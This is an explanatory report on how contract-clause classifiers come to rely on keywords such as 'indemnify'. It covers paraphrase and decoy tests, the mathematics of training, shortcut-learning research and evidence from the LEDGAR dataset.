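# Keyword reliance in text classifiers: testing contract-clause systems with paraphrases

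## What it means for a clause classifier to rely on a keyword

A clause classifier is a computer program that labels a contract clause by what it does, such as indemnity, termination or governing law. These labels are called clause categories. *A Survey of Classification Tasks and Approaches for Legal Contracts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) defines a clause as a part of a contract, usually a sentence long, that sets out an obligation, condition, right or requirement. A provision is a paragraph or section that may contain several clauses, though many papers use the two words loosely.

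Law firms and companies use clause classifiers because reading contracts by hand is slow and people miss things. A typical use is due diligence before one company buys another. The buyer's lawyers want to find every contract in which the target has promised to cover someone else's losses, and the target may have signed thousands. The classifier picks out the likely clauses and a lawyer reads those. Nobody reads the rest closely, so a clause the classifier misses can go unnoticed until somebody makes a claim under it.

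An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Osborne Clarke's *Spotlight on contractual indemnities* (2019), a law firm's guide, defines it as a promise to pay money when a specified event happens. This definition depends on the clause's effect and requires no particular wording. Other categories are also defined by effect. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025), a test collection for legal search systems, describes a termination-for-convenience clause as one that lets a party end the contract for any reason. It has separate entries for termination on breach, insolvency, change of control and force majeure (events outside a party's control). "Terminate" appears in all five descriptions, so a classifier cannot distinguish these clauses by that word alone.

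Lawyers tend to draft each kind of clause in standard wording, such as "shall indemnify and hold harmless" for an indemnity. A classifier trained on such clauses can do well by spotting "indemnify" and ignoring everything else, because the word and the category nearly always go together in its training data. "Indemnify" is then a trigger word, a word whose presence makes the classifier more likely to choose one category. If the classifier relies on the word so heavily that it errs when the word is missing or appears in the wrong kind of clause, it has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use.

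### How developers train and score a classifier

Lawyers, or annotators following their instructions, first label a few thousand clauses by hand. A learning algorithm then adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Developers hold back some clauses, chosen at random, and score the finished classifier on them. These clauses are called an in-distribution test set because they come from the same collection as the training examples, so they share the same drafting habits.

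The simplest classifiers still in use represent a text by TF-IDF, which counts its words and gives less weight to those common across the corpus. A BERT-type model is a neural network that developers train first to fill in hidden words in a large body of text, and then to classify clauses using labelled examples. A prompted language model is a general-purpose system that classifies a clause by following a written instruction, which typically contains the category's definition and the clause. The instruction includes either no labelled examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot).

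Prompting removes the need for a large labelled training set, as Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) point out in *LegalBench*, a collection of 162 legal tasks for language models. This is attractive because lawyers' time is expensive. Trained classifiers are still in use, though, and can be more accurate. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested ten open-source language models zero-shot on ContractNLI, where the task is to decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. The best model reached 81.2% accuracy, 5.7% below a trained BERT model. ContractNLI is related to clause classification but is a different task, and the models were compressed open ones, so the gap is weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

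The usual scores are easiest to define for a single category. For indemnities:

- Recall is the share of true indemnities that the classifier finds.
- Precision is the share of the clauses it flags that really are indemnities.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays low if either one is low.
- Accuracy is the share of all clauses, indemnities or not, that the classifier gets right.

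### Four versions of one clause

Suppose a classifier's only rule is to flag a clause as an indemnity if it contains "indemnify" or a related form such as "indemnity" or "indemnification".

| Version | Clause | Indemnity? | One-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | "Supplier shall indemnify and hold harmless Customer from any losses arising from third-party claims caused by Supplier's work." | Yes | Flags it, correctly |
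| Keyword-free paraphrase | "If a third party makes a claim against Customer because of Supplier's work, Supplier will pay whatever Customer loses as a result." | Yes | Misses it |
| Control paraphrase | "If a third party makes a claim against Customer because of Supplier's work, Supplier will indemnify Customer for the loss." | Yes | Flags it, correctly |
| Decoy | "The limits in Section 8 do not apply to amounts payable under Section 9 (Indemnification)." | No | Flags it, wrongly |

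The keyword-free paraphrase makes the supplier liable for the same loss, and for the same reason, as the standard wording, but the rule misses it. In due diligence, this is a more serious error than a false positive because the missed clause never reaches a lawyer.

The decoy is a clause that contains the trigger word but belongs to another category. This one lifts a cap on liability for money owed under a different section and mentions indemnification only because that is the other section's heading. Such cross-references are common in real contracts. Osborne Clarke suggest wording under which sums paid under "the indemnity in clause X" do not count towards the liability cap. *ACORD* (2025), an expert-annotated dataset for finding contract clauses, places queries about an "indemnification carveout" under limitation of liability and has a separate category for indemnification. Singh and colleagues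 describe the same kind of error in older classifiers, which flagged clauses as obligations because they contained common obligation words, even though the clauses imposed no obligation. Flagging a decoy wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time, which is much less harmful than missing an indemnity, at least until false flags become so frequent that the lawyer stops trusting any of them.

The control paraphrase is there because the keyword-free paraphrase differs from the standard wording in more than one word. The keyword-free version also opens with "if", sounds conversational, and omits "hold harmless", and any of these changes could cause a classifier to get it wrong. The control has the same opening and structure and also omits "hold harmless", but it keeps "indemnify". If a classifier gets the control right and the keyword-free version wrong, the missing keyword is the most likely explanation,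 though one pair of sentences isn't enough to confirm this.

Both paraphrases have to drop "hold harmless" because the phrase may itself be a trigger. According to Osborne Clarke, English and Scottish cases suggest that a clause with only those words could count as an indemnity. A test clause that kept the phrase would omit "indemnify" but still contain a strong surface cue.

### What the one-word rule scores

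An invented corpus shows how good such a rule can look. It has 10,000 clauses, of which 1,000 are indemnities.

| | Contains the word | Does not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnities | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other clauses | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,040 | 8,960 | 10,000 |

The rule finds 950 of the 1,000 indemnities, a recall of 95%. It flags 1,040 clauses in all, so its precision is 950/1,040, or 91.3%, and its F1 is about 0.93. It also correctly leaves 8,910 other clauses unflagged, for an accuracy of 98.6%. A developer who saw only these figures would have little reason to look further, even though the rule does not check who pays whom, or for what.

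Much of that accuracy comes from class imbalance. Nine in ten clauses are not indemnities, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time. *Thomson* (2026) describes a language model and tests it on yes/no questions about clause categories, where most of the correct answers are "no". It therefore reports macro F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so that a model gains nothing by always giving the more common answer. Macro F1 is a sensible way to handle imbalance, but it does not reveal reliance on a keyword, since the one-word rule still scores about 0.96 on the invented corpus.

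A random test set from the same corpus does not expose reliance on the keyword either. Among 1,000 clauses, there would be, on average, five indemnities without the keyword and nine other clauses with it. The one-word rule misclassifies all fourteen. A perfect classifier would therefore be only 1.4 points more accurate, a difference that is easy to attribute to a few bad labels.

If 30% of the indemnities in a set of contracts do not contain the word, the rule finds 700 of 1,000, and recall drops to 70%. If the other 9,000 clauses are unchanged, precision falls only to 88.6% and accuracy only to 96.1%, but a buyer's lawyers would be working from a list that lacked 300 indemnities.

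Classifiers can also get misleadingly high scores on real datasets. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audited a widely used fake-news corpus of 44,898 articles. A simple classifier that received only each article's subject field, and none of its text, scored 100%. Classifiers of legal text may have a similar problem. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) searches classifiers of UK Employment Tribunal decisions for phrases that give away the outcome.

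### Why this keyword is an unusual case

The word "indemnify" is real evidence that a clause is an indemnity. In the invented corpus, 10% of all clauses are indemnities, compared with 91.3% of clauses that contain the word and about 0.6% of those that don't. A lawyer skimming a contract would rightly rely on the word too. The subject field of a news article, by contrast, is no reason to believe or disbelieve the article, so a good classifier should ignore it.

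Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give a way to state the difference. They define two probabilities for a feature of a text, such as a word, and a label:

- The probability of necessity starts from an example that has both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else stood in the feature's place.
- The probability of sufficiency starts from an example that has neither. It is the chance that putting the feature in would produce the label.

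A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, since replacing it with another name wouldn't change the review's verdict. The word "not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency, because it can reverse a sentence's meaning, but the resulting meaning depends on the other words. Joshi and colleagues want a model to ignore the director's name and to use "not" together with the words around it.

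"Indemnify" is plainly not sufficient, as the decoy shows. Nor is it necessary in the everyday sense, because the keyword-free paraphrase is an indemnity without it. The technical measure would probably give a different answer on necessity. Joshi and colleagues replace the feature with a random word that fits the context, and most verbs that fit in "Supplier shall ___ Customer", such as "notify" or "invoice", would destroy the indemnity. Only a replacement that does the same job leaves the category standing. (They note the same thing about synonyms in their own examples.)

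If a tester deletes "indemnify" from a clause or replaces it with an unrelated verb, the prediction should change, so a change is not evidence of a fault in the classifier. It is fair to expect the classifier to use the word as evidence of a promise to indemnify and still recognise that promise when it is worded differently.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes the common intuition that spurious correlations are features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. How reliable "indemnify" is depends on who drafted the contracts. Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting, calls the word entrenched. In *"Indemnify" and Picking Your Battles Over Terminology*, he decides not to try to eliminate it from business contracts, but acknowledges that consumer contracts might be different. A classifier trained on business contracts could therefore do worse on consumer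 contracts.

Some drafters avoid the word. In *Indemnification*, a column in the Michigan Bar Journal, Ammon (2013) tells lawyers to replace it with "pay for" because clients understand that. He prints a complete "loss-payment clause" whose text does not use the word, but the heading adds "also known as Indemnification", so the keyword would still reach a classifier that received the heading along with the text. Common Paper's *Indemnity Clauses in Contracts* explains that its standard agreement has the provider "pay for" the customer's losses from certain lawsuits, but the agreement itself uses "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless".

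Other rewording is deliberate. Adams (2012), in *Revisiting "Indemnify"*, suggests using "will be liable to" when the other side balks at an indemnity. A reader commented on the post that this could hide a problem if the other side accepted the phrase without seeing it as equivalent. In this report, clauses that "evade" a classifier include both those reworded deliberately and those that differ through ordinary variation in drafting. The classifier makes the same mistake in both cases, and ordinary variation is probably a much more common cause.

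However, a clause that loses the word may no longer be an indemnity. In *Optimal Contract Language Requires More Than Enthusiasm*, Adams examines a plain-language contract from GE Aviation. The old clause made the customer liable if certain things happened, even if the customer was not at fault. The new clause only makes a party liable for its own breach of the contract, so a classifier would be right to stop labeling it an indemnity.

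## Why training on standard wording produces keyword reliance

Training changes a classifier mainly in response to the errors it still makes. If one word already gives the right answer on most of the training clauses, there is little error left for the classifier to learn anything else from. This is easy to follow in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use, because the arithmetic is short.

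### The update to a word's weight

Logistic regression keeps one weight for every word. To score a clause, it multiplies each weight by the word's value x in that clause (1 or 0 for present or absent, or the TF-IDF value), adds up the products and a constant, the intercept, and converts the total z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The label y is 1 for an indemnity and 0 for anything else. The weights usually start at zero, and each training step changes every one of them by the same rule:

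new weight = old weight − η × Σ (p − y) × x

The sum runs over the training clauses, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A clause without the word has x = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. An indemnity that contains the word raises the word's weight by 0.5η if the classifier gives the clause a probability of 0.5, but only by 0.02η if the probability is 0.98.

A hypothetical training set contains 100 indemnities and 100 other clauses. "Indemnify" appears in 95 of the indemnities and in none of the other clauses. "Losses" appears in 60 indemnities, 57 of which also contain "indemnify", and in 20 other clauses. Before training, every clause has a 0.5 probability of being an indemnity, so the first step, with learning rate η, raises the weight of "indemnify" by 47.5η and the weight of "losses" by 20η.

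Now suppose that training has fitted the keyword and the intercept and nothing else. The classifier gives 0.98 to clauses with "indemnify" and 0.05 to clauses without it, which is about right, since only 5 of those 105 clauses are indemnities. The next update to "losses" looks very different from the first (all figures are multiples of η):

| Clauses containing "losses" | Number | Change at the start | Change once the keyword fits |
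|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnities with "indemnify" | 57 | +28.5 | +1.1 |
| Indemnities without "indemnify" | 3 | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| Other clauses | 20 | −10.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 80 | +20.0 | +3.0 |

The 57 clauses with both words provided most of the evidence that "losses" goes with indemnities, but they now have almost no effect on training updates. The classifier now depends on three clauses to learn about other wording. In real contracts, those three would probably differ from one another too ("will pay whatever Customer loses", "shall bear the cost"), so the classifier would have only one clause from which to learn each alternative phrase.

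Longer training would not fix this in a classifier that uses only these two words. As training continues, the weight of "losses" approaches ln 6, or about 1.79, the same value it would approach if "indemnify" were deleted from every clause before training. But a clause with "losses" and no keyword still gets a probability of only 13%, because 3 of the 23 such clauses in the training set are indemnities. If the keyword had been deleted first, the same clause would get 75% (60 of 80). The classifier has learned that a clause without "indemnify" is probably something else, which is true of its training data but wrong for contracts whose drafters avoid the word.

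A real classifier uses thousands of words, so it can fit the five awkward indemnities in other ways, for example through a party's name that occurs in only one of them. Learning that name doesn't help it recognise the next paraphrase. Developers also tend to stop training early or penalise large weights, and both leave rare clauses poorly fitted. One common penalty, on the squares of the weights, spreads some weight from the keyword to phrases that usually appear with it, such as "hold harmless". The classifier then depends on a small group of standard phrases, which is better than depending on one word but doesn't help with a clause that contains none of them.

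### Neural models learn the easy cue first

A BERT-type model has no single weight for "indemnify", but developers usually train it with the same measure of error, cross-entropy. The derivative of that error with respect to the model's output score is again p − y, and the updates to all the earlier layers are multiples of it. A clause that the model already classifies correctly and confidently therefore barely changes any of the model's weights.

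Geirhos and colleagues also argue that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They add that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure above, is biased towards simple functions. They compare this to the blocking effect in animal learning. An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn a new signal that predicts the food equally well.

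A pre-trained network might do better. In TF-IDF, "indemnify" and "reimburse" are unrelated columns, whereas BERT has been trained on both words in many contexts and can represent them as similar, so some of what it learns about one could carry over to the other. That doesn't establish whether it learns to recognise the promise these words express. The best evidence on that question comes from work on reading comprehension.

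Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, studied models that answer questions about a passage. The difficult skill they chose was recognising a paraphrase. In one example, the model must find who "was named the most influential music girl" in a passage where Forbes rated Beyonce "the most powerful female musician". The hard version of the passage mentions another singer, Lisa, so a model has to match the two wordings. The easy version leaves Lisa out, so a model can answer by picking the only person's name. Lai and colleagues built 7,072 such pairs from an existing dataset. They built another 8,514 in which the easy passage has a sentence that shares most of its words with the question, and the hard passage has only a paraphrase of that sentence.

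Lai and colleagues first trained BERT on the easy and hard versions separately. On the first set of pairs, it reached an F1 of 90% on its own training questions after 250 steps with the easy version and 350 with the hard one. (F1 here measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one.) The easy version also needed fewer units. With part of BERT's last layer masked, 96 units were enough to reach 91% on the easy questions, compared with 384 on the hard ones.

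They then mixed the two versions. BiDAF, an older neural model, scored 69% on hard test questions after training on hard questions alone, and 55% when nine in ten training questions were easy. So even a fairly simple model could learn to match paraphrases, but it did worse when most of its training questions did not require it to. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model also saw far fewer hard questions. In a set of contracts, the two causes occur together, because every indemnity in standard wording replaces one worded differently. In the invented training set above, 95 of the 100 indemnities are easy.

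Scores recorded during training also show BiDAF learning easy questions first. With 90% easy questions, its score on easy test questions rose quickly in the first 300 steps and then stayed at about 85%, while its score on hard ones hardly moved during the next 800. With 10% easy questions, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points and then narrowed only slightly, to 24. Lai and colleagues suggest that the optimiser takes the easiest way to reduce the total error and that the few unsolved questions then have too little influence. They offer this as a guess because they measured scores and not gradients, but one would expect the same from the arithmetic of logistic regression.

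Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, found the same order of learning with single words. Their main task was to decide whether two Chinese questions mean the same thing. They listed every word that occurred at least three times in the training data and appeared with one label at least 80% of the time. "Indemnify" would easily meet that threshold in the previous section's invented corpus. About 41% of the training examples contained a listed word. In BERT and two similar models, the training error fell faster on those examples than on the rest.

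The effect on predictions was less uniform. Du and colleagues selected the test examples in which one of the listed words had the most influence on the prediction, and checked whether the models chose that word's label more often than on listed-word examples in general. The increase averaged 26% in one comparison and 6% or 7% in two others, but two of the six comparisons showed no increase. Du and colleagues attributed one of these exceptions to a second shortcut, the number of words the two questions share.

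### Negation, word overlap and identity terms

Word overlap is an old problem in natural language inference, where a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. In many training examples where it does, the second sentence also repeats most of the first sentence's words, so a model can learn to count shared words. ContractNLI applies natural language inference to non-disclosure agreements.

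HANS, a test set from 2019, consists of sentence pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The second sentence follows from the first in only some of the pairs. Joshi and colleagues tested two trained models on it. BERT was right on 99.2% of the pairs where the second sentence follows and on 12.9% of the pairs where it doesn't. RoBERTa-large, a bigger model of the same type, scored 99.9% and 56.2%.

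They then took pairs with high word overlap from MNLI, the training dataset. On the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, BERT now scored 82.5% and RoBERTa 93.6%. Both sets were supposed to measure the same reliance on overlap, but HANS also uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that open with "Probably", and these may have caused some of the failures. Paraphrased contract clauses can introduce the same problem, so the control paraphrase has to be as unusual as the keyword-free one.

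Negation words are another shortcut in inference data. People who write examples for these datasets often write a contradiction by negating the first sentence, so "not" becomes strongly associated with that label. Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar result on a dataset of arguments, where BERT could beat chance at picking the right argument just by detecting "not".

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that in data on toxic comments, terms related to gender or race often correlate with the label "toxic", so a filter can learn to flag the mere mention of a group. This is worse than relying on "indemnify", because naming a group is not evidence of toxicity. Researchers disagree about whether the two kinds of reliance belong in the same category.

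### Which theory fits "indemnify"

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, each should account for half of the examples that contain any given word. Their example is "amazing", which is more common in favourable film reviews. A competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Gardner and colleagues therefore count every correlation between a single word and a label as an artefact, however natural it looks.

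Artefacts can arise when someone draws examples from a balanced source, where half the examples containing any given word are positive, and discards some of them. If a share r of the negative examples containing a certain word is discarded, the share of positives among the remaining examples with that word is 1/(2 − r). This is 50% when r = 0 and about 91% when r = 0.9. Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't change this share, so ten times as many agreements from the same kind of drafter would tie "indemnify" to indemnities just as closely.

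Gardner and colleagues also gave models single words without context to test whether they had learned such correlations. On SNLI, an inference dataset, the words most strongly correlated with a label raised that label's predicted probability by 8 to 15 points more than the most weakly correlated words did. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2 points. The strongly correlated words included ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "there", so a classifier can have many weak triggers besides an obvious strong one. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

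This view is too strict a standard for a working clause classifier. No body of contracts has "indemnify" appearing half the time in some other type of clause, and a classifier that treated the word as uninformative would ignore good evidence. Gardner and colleagues partly concede this, saying that using "amazing" helps if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately and is a problem only if the goal is to find out whether a machine understands language. A law firm has the first goal when it uses the classifier and something close to the second when it tests it. For testing, it makes sense to build a set in which decoys balance the standard clauses, so that the keyword does not predict the label.

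*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) exposes a weakness in the strict view by extending it to combinations of words. It argues that a model that can exploit single words can also exploit some combinations, so those combinations should count as spurious too. By that reasoning, even "shall indemnify Customer" would be suspect, although it states an indemnity about as directly as a drafter can. *Informativeness and Invariance* also questions the assumption that all correlations between words and labels have the same status.

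Joshi and colleagues sort these correlations by how they arise. A film's title can correlate with favourable reviews without making them favourable, for instance because someone collected the reviews with a search engine that returns positive reviews of famous films. "Not" correlates with contradictions partly because it creates them. Both processes apply to "indemnify": the verb creates the promise, and drafters use it out of habit in far more of these promises than they need to. Joshi and colleagues consider reliance on such a word a fault only when the model fails to use the other words that matter.

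That describes a classifier that fails on decoys very well. It fits the keyword-free paraphrase less well. Their probability of necessity changes one word and holds the rest of the clause fixed, whereas a paraphrase changes nearly everything. "Indemnify" can therefore score high on necessity even in a set of contracts where 30% of the indemnities never use it. (A later proposal, *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024), estimates necessity and sufficiency for the features in a network's last layer instead of for words. In principle, one of those features could respond to the promise however the drafter words it.)

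One of their experiments bears on paraphrases. They trained RoBERTa only on inference pairs with high word overlap, and balanced the labels so that overlap did not predict the answer. The model still did badly on pairs with low overlap, especially where the second sentence followed from the first. It may need to know synonyms for high-overlap pairs but facts about the world for low-overlap ones. Removing the correlation between overlap and label had not taught it what it needed for the low-overlap pairs. Similarly, adding hundreds of decoys to the training data can make a classifier rely less on "indemnify", but it will still have seen hardly any indemnities that are worded differently.

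Geirhos and colleagues avoid the dispute about the word by using "shortcut" to mean the rule, which passes an in-distribution test but fails when the data change. In one of their examples, standard networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant". Texture is a real attribute of elephants, but the networks mistakenly treat it as the definition. A classifier that equates "indemnify" with indemnity makes the same mistake. The cat example is a better match than their other well-known example, a network that recognises cows by the grass they stand on, because grass is not part of a cow.

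Of these accounts, Geirhos and colleagues' fits "indemnify" best, because it covers both missed paraphrases and false flags on decoys without requiring the classifier to ignore the word. It depends on first specifying what the classifier was meant to recognise, which the definition already does for a clause category defined by legal effect.

### Planting a keyword on purpose

Reasonable and unreasonable reliance on a word like "indemnify" are hard to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by using a word with no bearing on the label. They removed "honestly" from a set of Yelp reviews, then inserted it in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reviews with one, two, three, four and five stars, respectively. They did the same with a version of the Go Emotions dataset reduced to four emotions, raising the rate from zero for neutral texts to 100% for excited ones.

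They fine-tuned BERT on these texts and tested it twice, once with "honestly" planted at the same rates as in training and once with the rates reversed, so that every one-star review had the word and no five-star review did. Reversing the rates lowered accuracy, averaged over five runs, from 63.4% to 36.4% on Yelp and from 91.4% to 20.3% on Go Emotions. Macro F1 on Go Emotions, which weights the four emotions equally, fell less steeply, from 0.83 to 0.35.

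Zhou and colleagues also tested BERT on texts with no planted word. Accuracy on Yelp was 54.0%, well below 63.4%, so some of the apparent skill had come from the planted word. On Go Emotions, accuracy was 88.8% and macro F1 was 0.71. BERT had evidently learned a good deal about how people express emotions, yet it performed badly when "honestly" pointed to the wrong answer. Removing a trigger word and putting it in the wrong place are different tests, and a classifier may do tolerably on one and very badly on the other. A clause test therefore needs both keyword-free paraphrases and decoys, in which the keyword points to the wrong answer.

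Weaker planted correlations did much less damage. When Zhou and colleagues cut all the training rates to 60% of their original values, BERT lost 2.8 points on Yelp and 5.5 on Go Emotions in the reversed test. A classifier's reliance on "indemnify" should therefore depend heavily on how closely the word follows the category in the training contracts.

Another version of the experiment used phrases drawn at random from a set of 15, including "frankly speaking" and "to tell the truth", instead of always using "honestly". BERT's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 44.8% on Yelp and from 91.0% to 50.2% on Go Emotions. These drops are smaller than those with one word, but they show that a group of related phrases can also act as a trigger.

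The family of words that trigger a label can even include words the model never saw in training. Zhou and colleagues tied high ratings to a sentence naming a country and low ratings to one naming a city, then used different countries and cities in the test. BERT's score on Yelp still fell from 65.0% to 38.1%. Similarly, a clause classifier may recognise an indemnity that says "reimburse" because the word is close to "indemnify", but this also means that a tester who only swaps one for the other may leave the trigger largely in place.

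The table gives macro F1 when the planting rates are kept and when they are reversed. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama models, which are general-purpose language models from Meta, on the same planted data. The last three rows show methods that other researchers designed to resist shortcuts. A2R and CR are meant to pick out the part of a text that justifies the label, and AFR retrains BERT's last layer with more weight on examples from under-represented groups.

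| Model or method | Yelp, one word | Yelp, 15 phrases | Go Emotions, one word | Go Emotions, 15 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.625 → 0.314 | 0.634 → 0.431 | 0.834 → 0.353 | 0.826 → 0.489 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 → 0.472 | 0.558 → 0.499 | 0.761 → 0.442 | 0.656 → 0.572 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.723 → 0.161 | 0.439 → 0.297 | 0.675 → 0.565 | 0.752 → 0.730 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.555 → 0.456 | 0.701 → 0.691 | 0.714 → 0.485 | 0.765 → 0.574 |
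| A2R | 0.536 → 0.438 | 0.508 → 0.459 | 0.530 → 0.380 | 0.528 → 0.367 |
| CR | 0.533 → 0.324 | 0.523 → 0.370 | 0.483 → 0.175 | 0.446 → 0.286 |
| AFR | 0.638 → 0.329 | 0.641 → 0.423 | 0.826 → 0.376 | 0.820 → 0.371 |

The Llama models' scores mostly fell less than BERT's, but a larger model didn't always have a smaller fall. The largest, Llama 2 13B, had the worst fall in the table, from 0.723 to 0.161. Zhou and colleagues don't mark that fall as statistically significant, so it probably varied a lot between runs and is weak evidence.

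The purpose-built methods are less impressive than their smaller drops in score suggest. On Go Emotions with one planted word, A2R lost only 0.15, but it started at 0.530, compared with 0.834 for BERT, and under reversal it ended barely ahead of BERT. The country-and-city version barely affected A2R on Yelp, where its score fell from 0.505 to 0.501. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because A2R selects whole sentences and could leave out the one that named the place. When they tied the label to a formal or casual writing style, A2R lost more than BERT on Yelp.

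Much stronger systems have since replaced the models tested, which were BERT from 2018 and Llama models from 2023 and 2024. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers are still studying the question, and the 2026 study of UK Employment Tribunal decisions looks for phrases that reveal the outcome to a classifier. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on the planted data, so their figures do not apply to a language model that classifies clauses from a written instruction and has never seen the training set.

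## What contract datasets show about keyword reliance

The most direct test of keyword reliance in contracts would be to run a trained clause classifier on paraphrases that omit the keywords, but as of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a test. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from studies that compare word-count classifiers with neural ones on the same clauses, or that train a classifier on one kind of legal text and test it on another. The most useful single source is LEDGAR (Tuggener, von Däniken and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a dataset of the same name and reports both kinds of experiment.

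### Labels taken from headings

Companies that do business in the United States file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them online. Tuggener and colleagues downloaded 117,578 of these contracts, filed from 2016 to 2019. They searched them for paragraphs that open with bold or underlined words, followed by a full stop or colon and then ordinary text. They used the opening words as the label and the rest as the provision. The labels come from the people who drafted the contracts, and no annotator checked them.

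| Step | Provisions left | Labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Initial scrape | 1,850,284 | 183,622 |
| Remove duplicate provisions | 1,081,177 | 182,328 |
| Split combined labels, merge singular and plural | 1,081,177 | 158,842 |
| Remove labels found in fewer than five contracts | 908,465 | 21,003 |
| Remove labels concentrated in a few contracts | 846,274 | 12,608 |

Duplicates made up 42% of the initial scrape, so a lot of standard wording is copied text. Tuggener and colleagues do not describe removing near-duplicates, such as two governing-law clauses that differ only in the name of the state. They split the provisions at random into training, development and test sets. A test provision can therefore have a near-duplicate in the training set, and a classifier can label it correctly by recognising the template.

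The last two steps removed another 235,000 provisions because their headings were unusual. A drafter who invents a heading may well word the clause differently too, so LEDGAR is probably more uniform than the contracts it came from.

Using headings as labels also makes the categories depend on wording. LEDGAR kept "withholding taxes", "withholding of tax" and "tax withholding" as three separate labels, although they seem to mean the same thing. An indemnity under the heading "Miscellaneous" is labelled "miscellaneous", so a classifier that correctly identified it as an indemnity would be scored as wrong.

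### Two conclusions from the same scores

Tuggener and colleagues compared five classifiers. The crudest assigns a label whenever the label's name occurs in the provision. Another is logistic regression on TF-IDF values for single words. Two more are small neural networks that average the vectors of a provision's words, and one of these has an attention layer that gives some words more weight. The fifth is DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT.

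The scores below are micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all labels before calculating precision and recall, so common labels count for more. The first column covers the 13 most common labels, the second covers 1,442 labels that each occur at least 100 times, and the third covers 46 labels that a lawyer chose as typical of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs).

| Classifier | 13 labels | 1,442 labels | 46 NDA labels |
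|---|---|---|---|
| Label name | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| TF-IDF logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Averaged word vectors with attention | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| DistilBERT | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Tuggener and colleagues conclude that matching keywords from the labels does not easily solve the task. This appears to conflict with their other conclusion, that the task seems to depend strongly on associations between individual keywords and labels.

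The first conclusion rules out only one crude keyword rule, a literal search for the label's name. "This Agreement is governed by the laws of Delaware" does not contain "governing law", yet a classifier could label it correctly from the words "governed" and "laws" without understanding the sentence. Merging singular and plural labels may also have made the rule perform worse. The 13 labels include "Governing Laws", "Entire Agreements" and "Terminations", and a literal search for those plurals would miss many clauses that use the singular.

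For the second conclusion, Tuggener and colleagues cite logistic regression's high recall (0.78 on the 1,442 labels, compared with 0.67 for DistilBERT) and its strong macro-F1. They argue that logistic regression takes each word as a direct input and so can learn its link to a label from few examples, whereas the neural models receive a summary of the whole provision.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because DistilBERT's scores for rare labels were too unreliable for setting a threshold, so it assigned those labels far too often. In a fourth experiment, with 945 labels, its precision fell to 0.20. The first column of the table is better evidence for the second conclusion, since it shows a classifier that ignores word order scoring within 0.02 of DistilBERT. Both conclusions can be true, because logistic regression learns many useful words besides the label's name.

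Neither the 13 common labels nor the 46 NDA labels include indemnification. The common labels are mostly routine provisions such as severability, notices and counterparts, whose wording probably varies less than a negotiated indemnity's. The 0.93 score may therefore overstate how well word counts would work on indemnities.

### From securities filings to other agreements

Tuggener and colleagues also tested the NDA classifiers on agreements from outside the securities filings. They collected English NDAs from the internet, and three legal professionals labelled 14,142 provisions under their company's guidelines. The researchers matched 46 of the company's labels to LEDGAR labels by name. For comparison, they trained new classifiers on the outside agreements.

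| Micro-F1 | Trained and tested on LEDGAR | Trained on LEDGAR, tested on outside NDAs | Trained and tested on outside NDAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| DistilBERT | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Unfamiliar wording can explain only part of logistic regression's fall from 0.92 to 0.48. The model reached only 0.76 even when trained on the outside agreements, so about a third of the fall remains when the training and test data match. The outside data are harder in at least two ways. They provide roughly 9,900 training examples instead of 77,000, and 51% of their provisions have more than one label, compared with 8% in LEDGAR.

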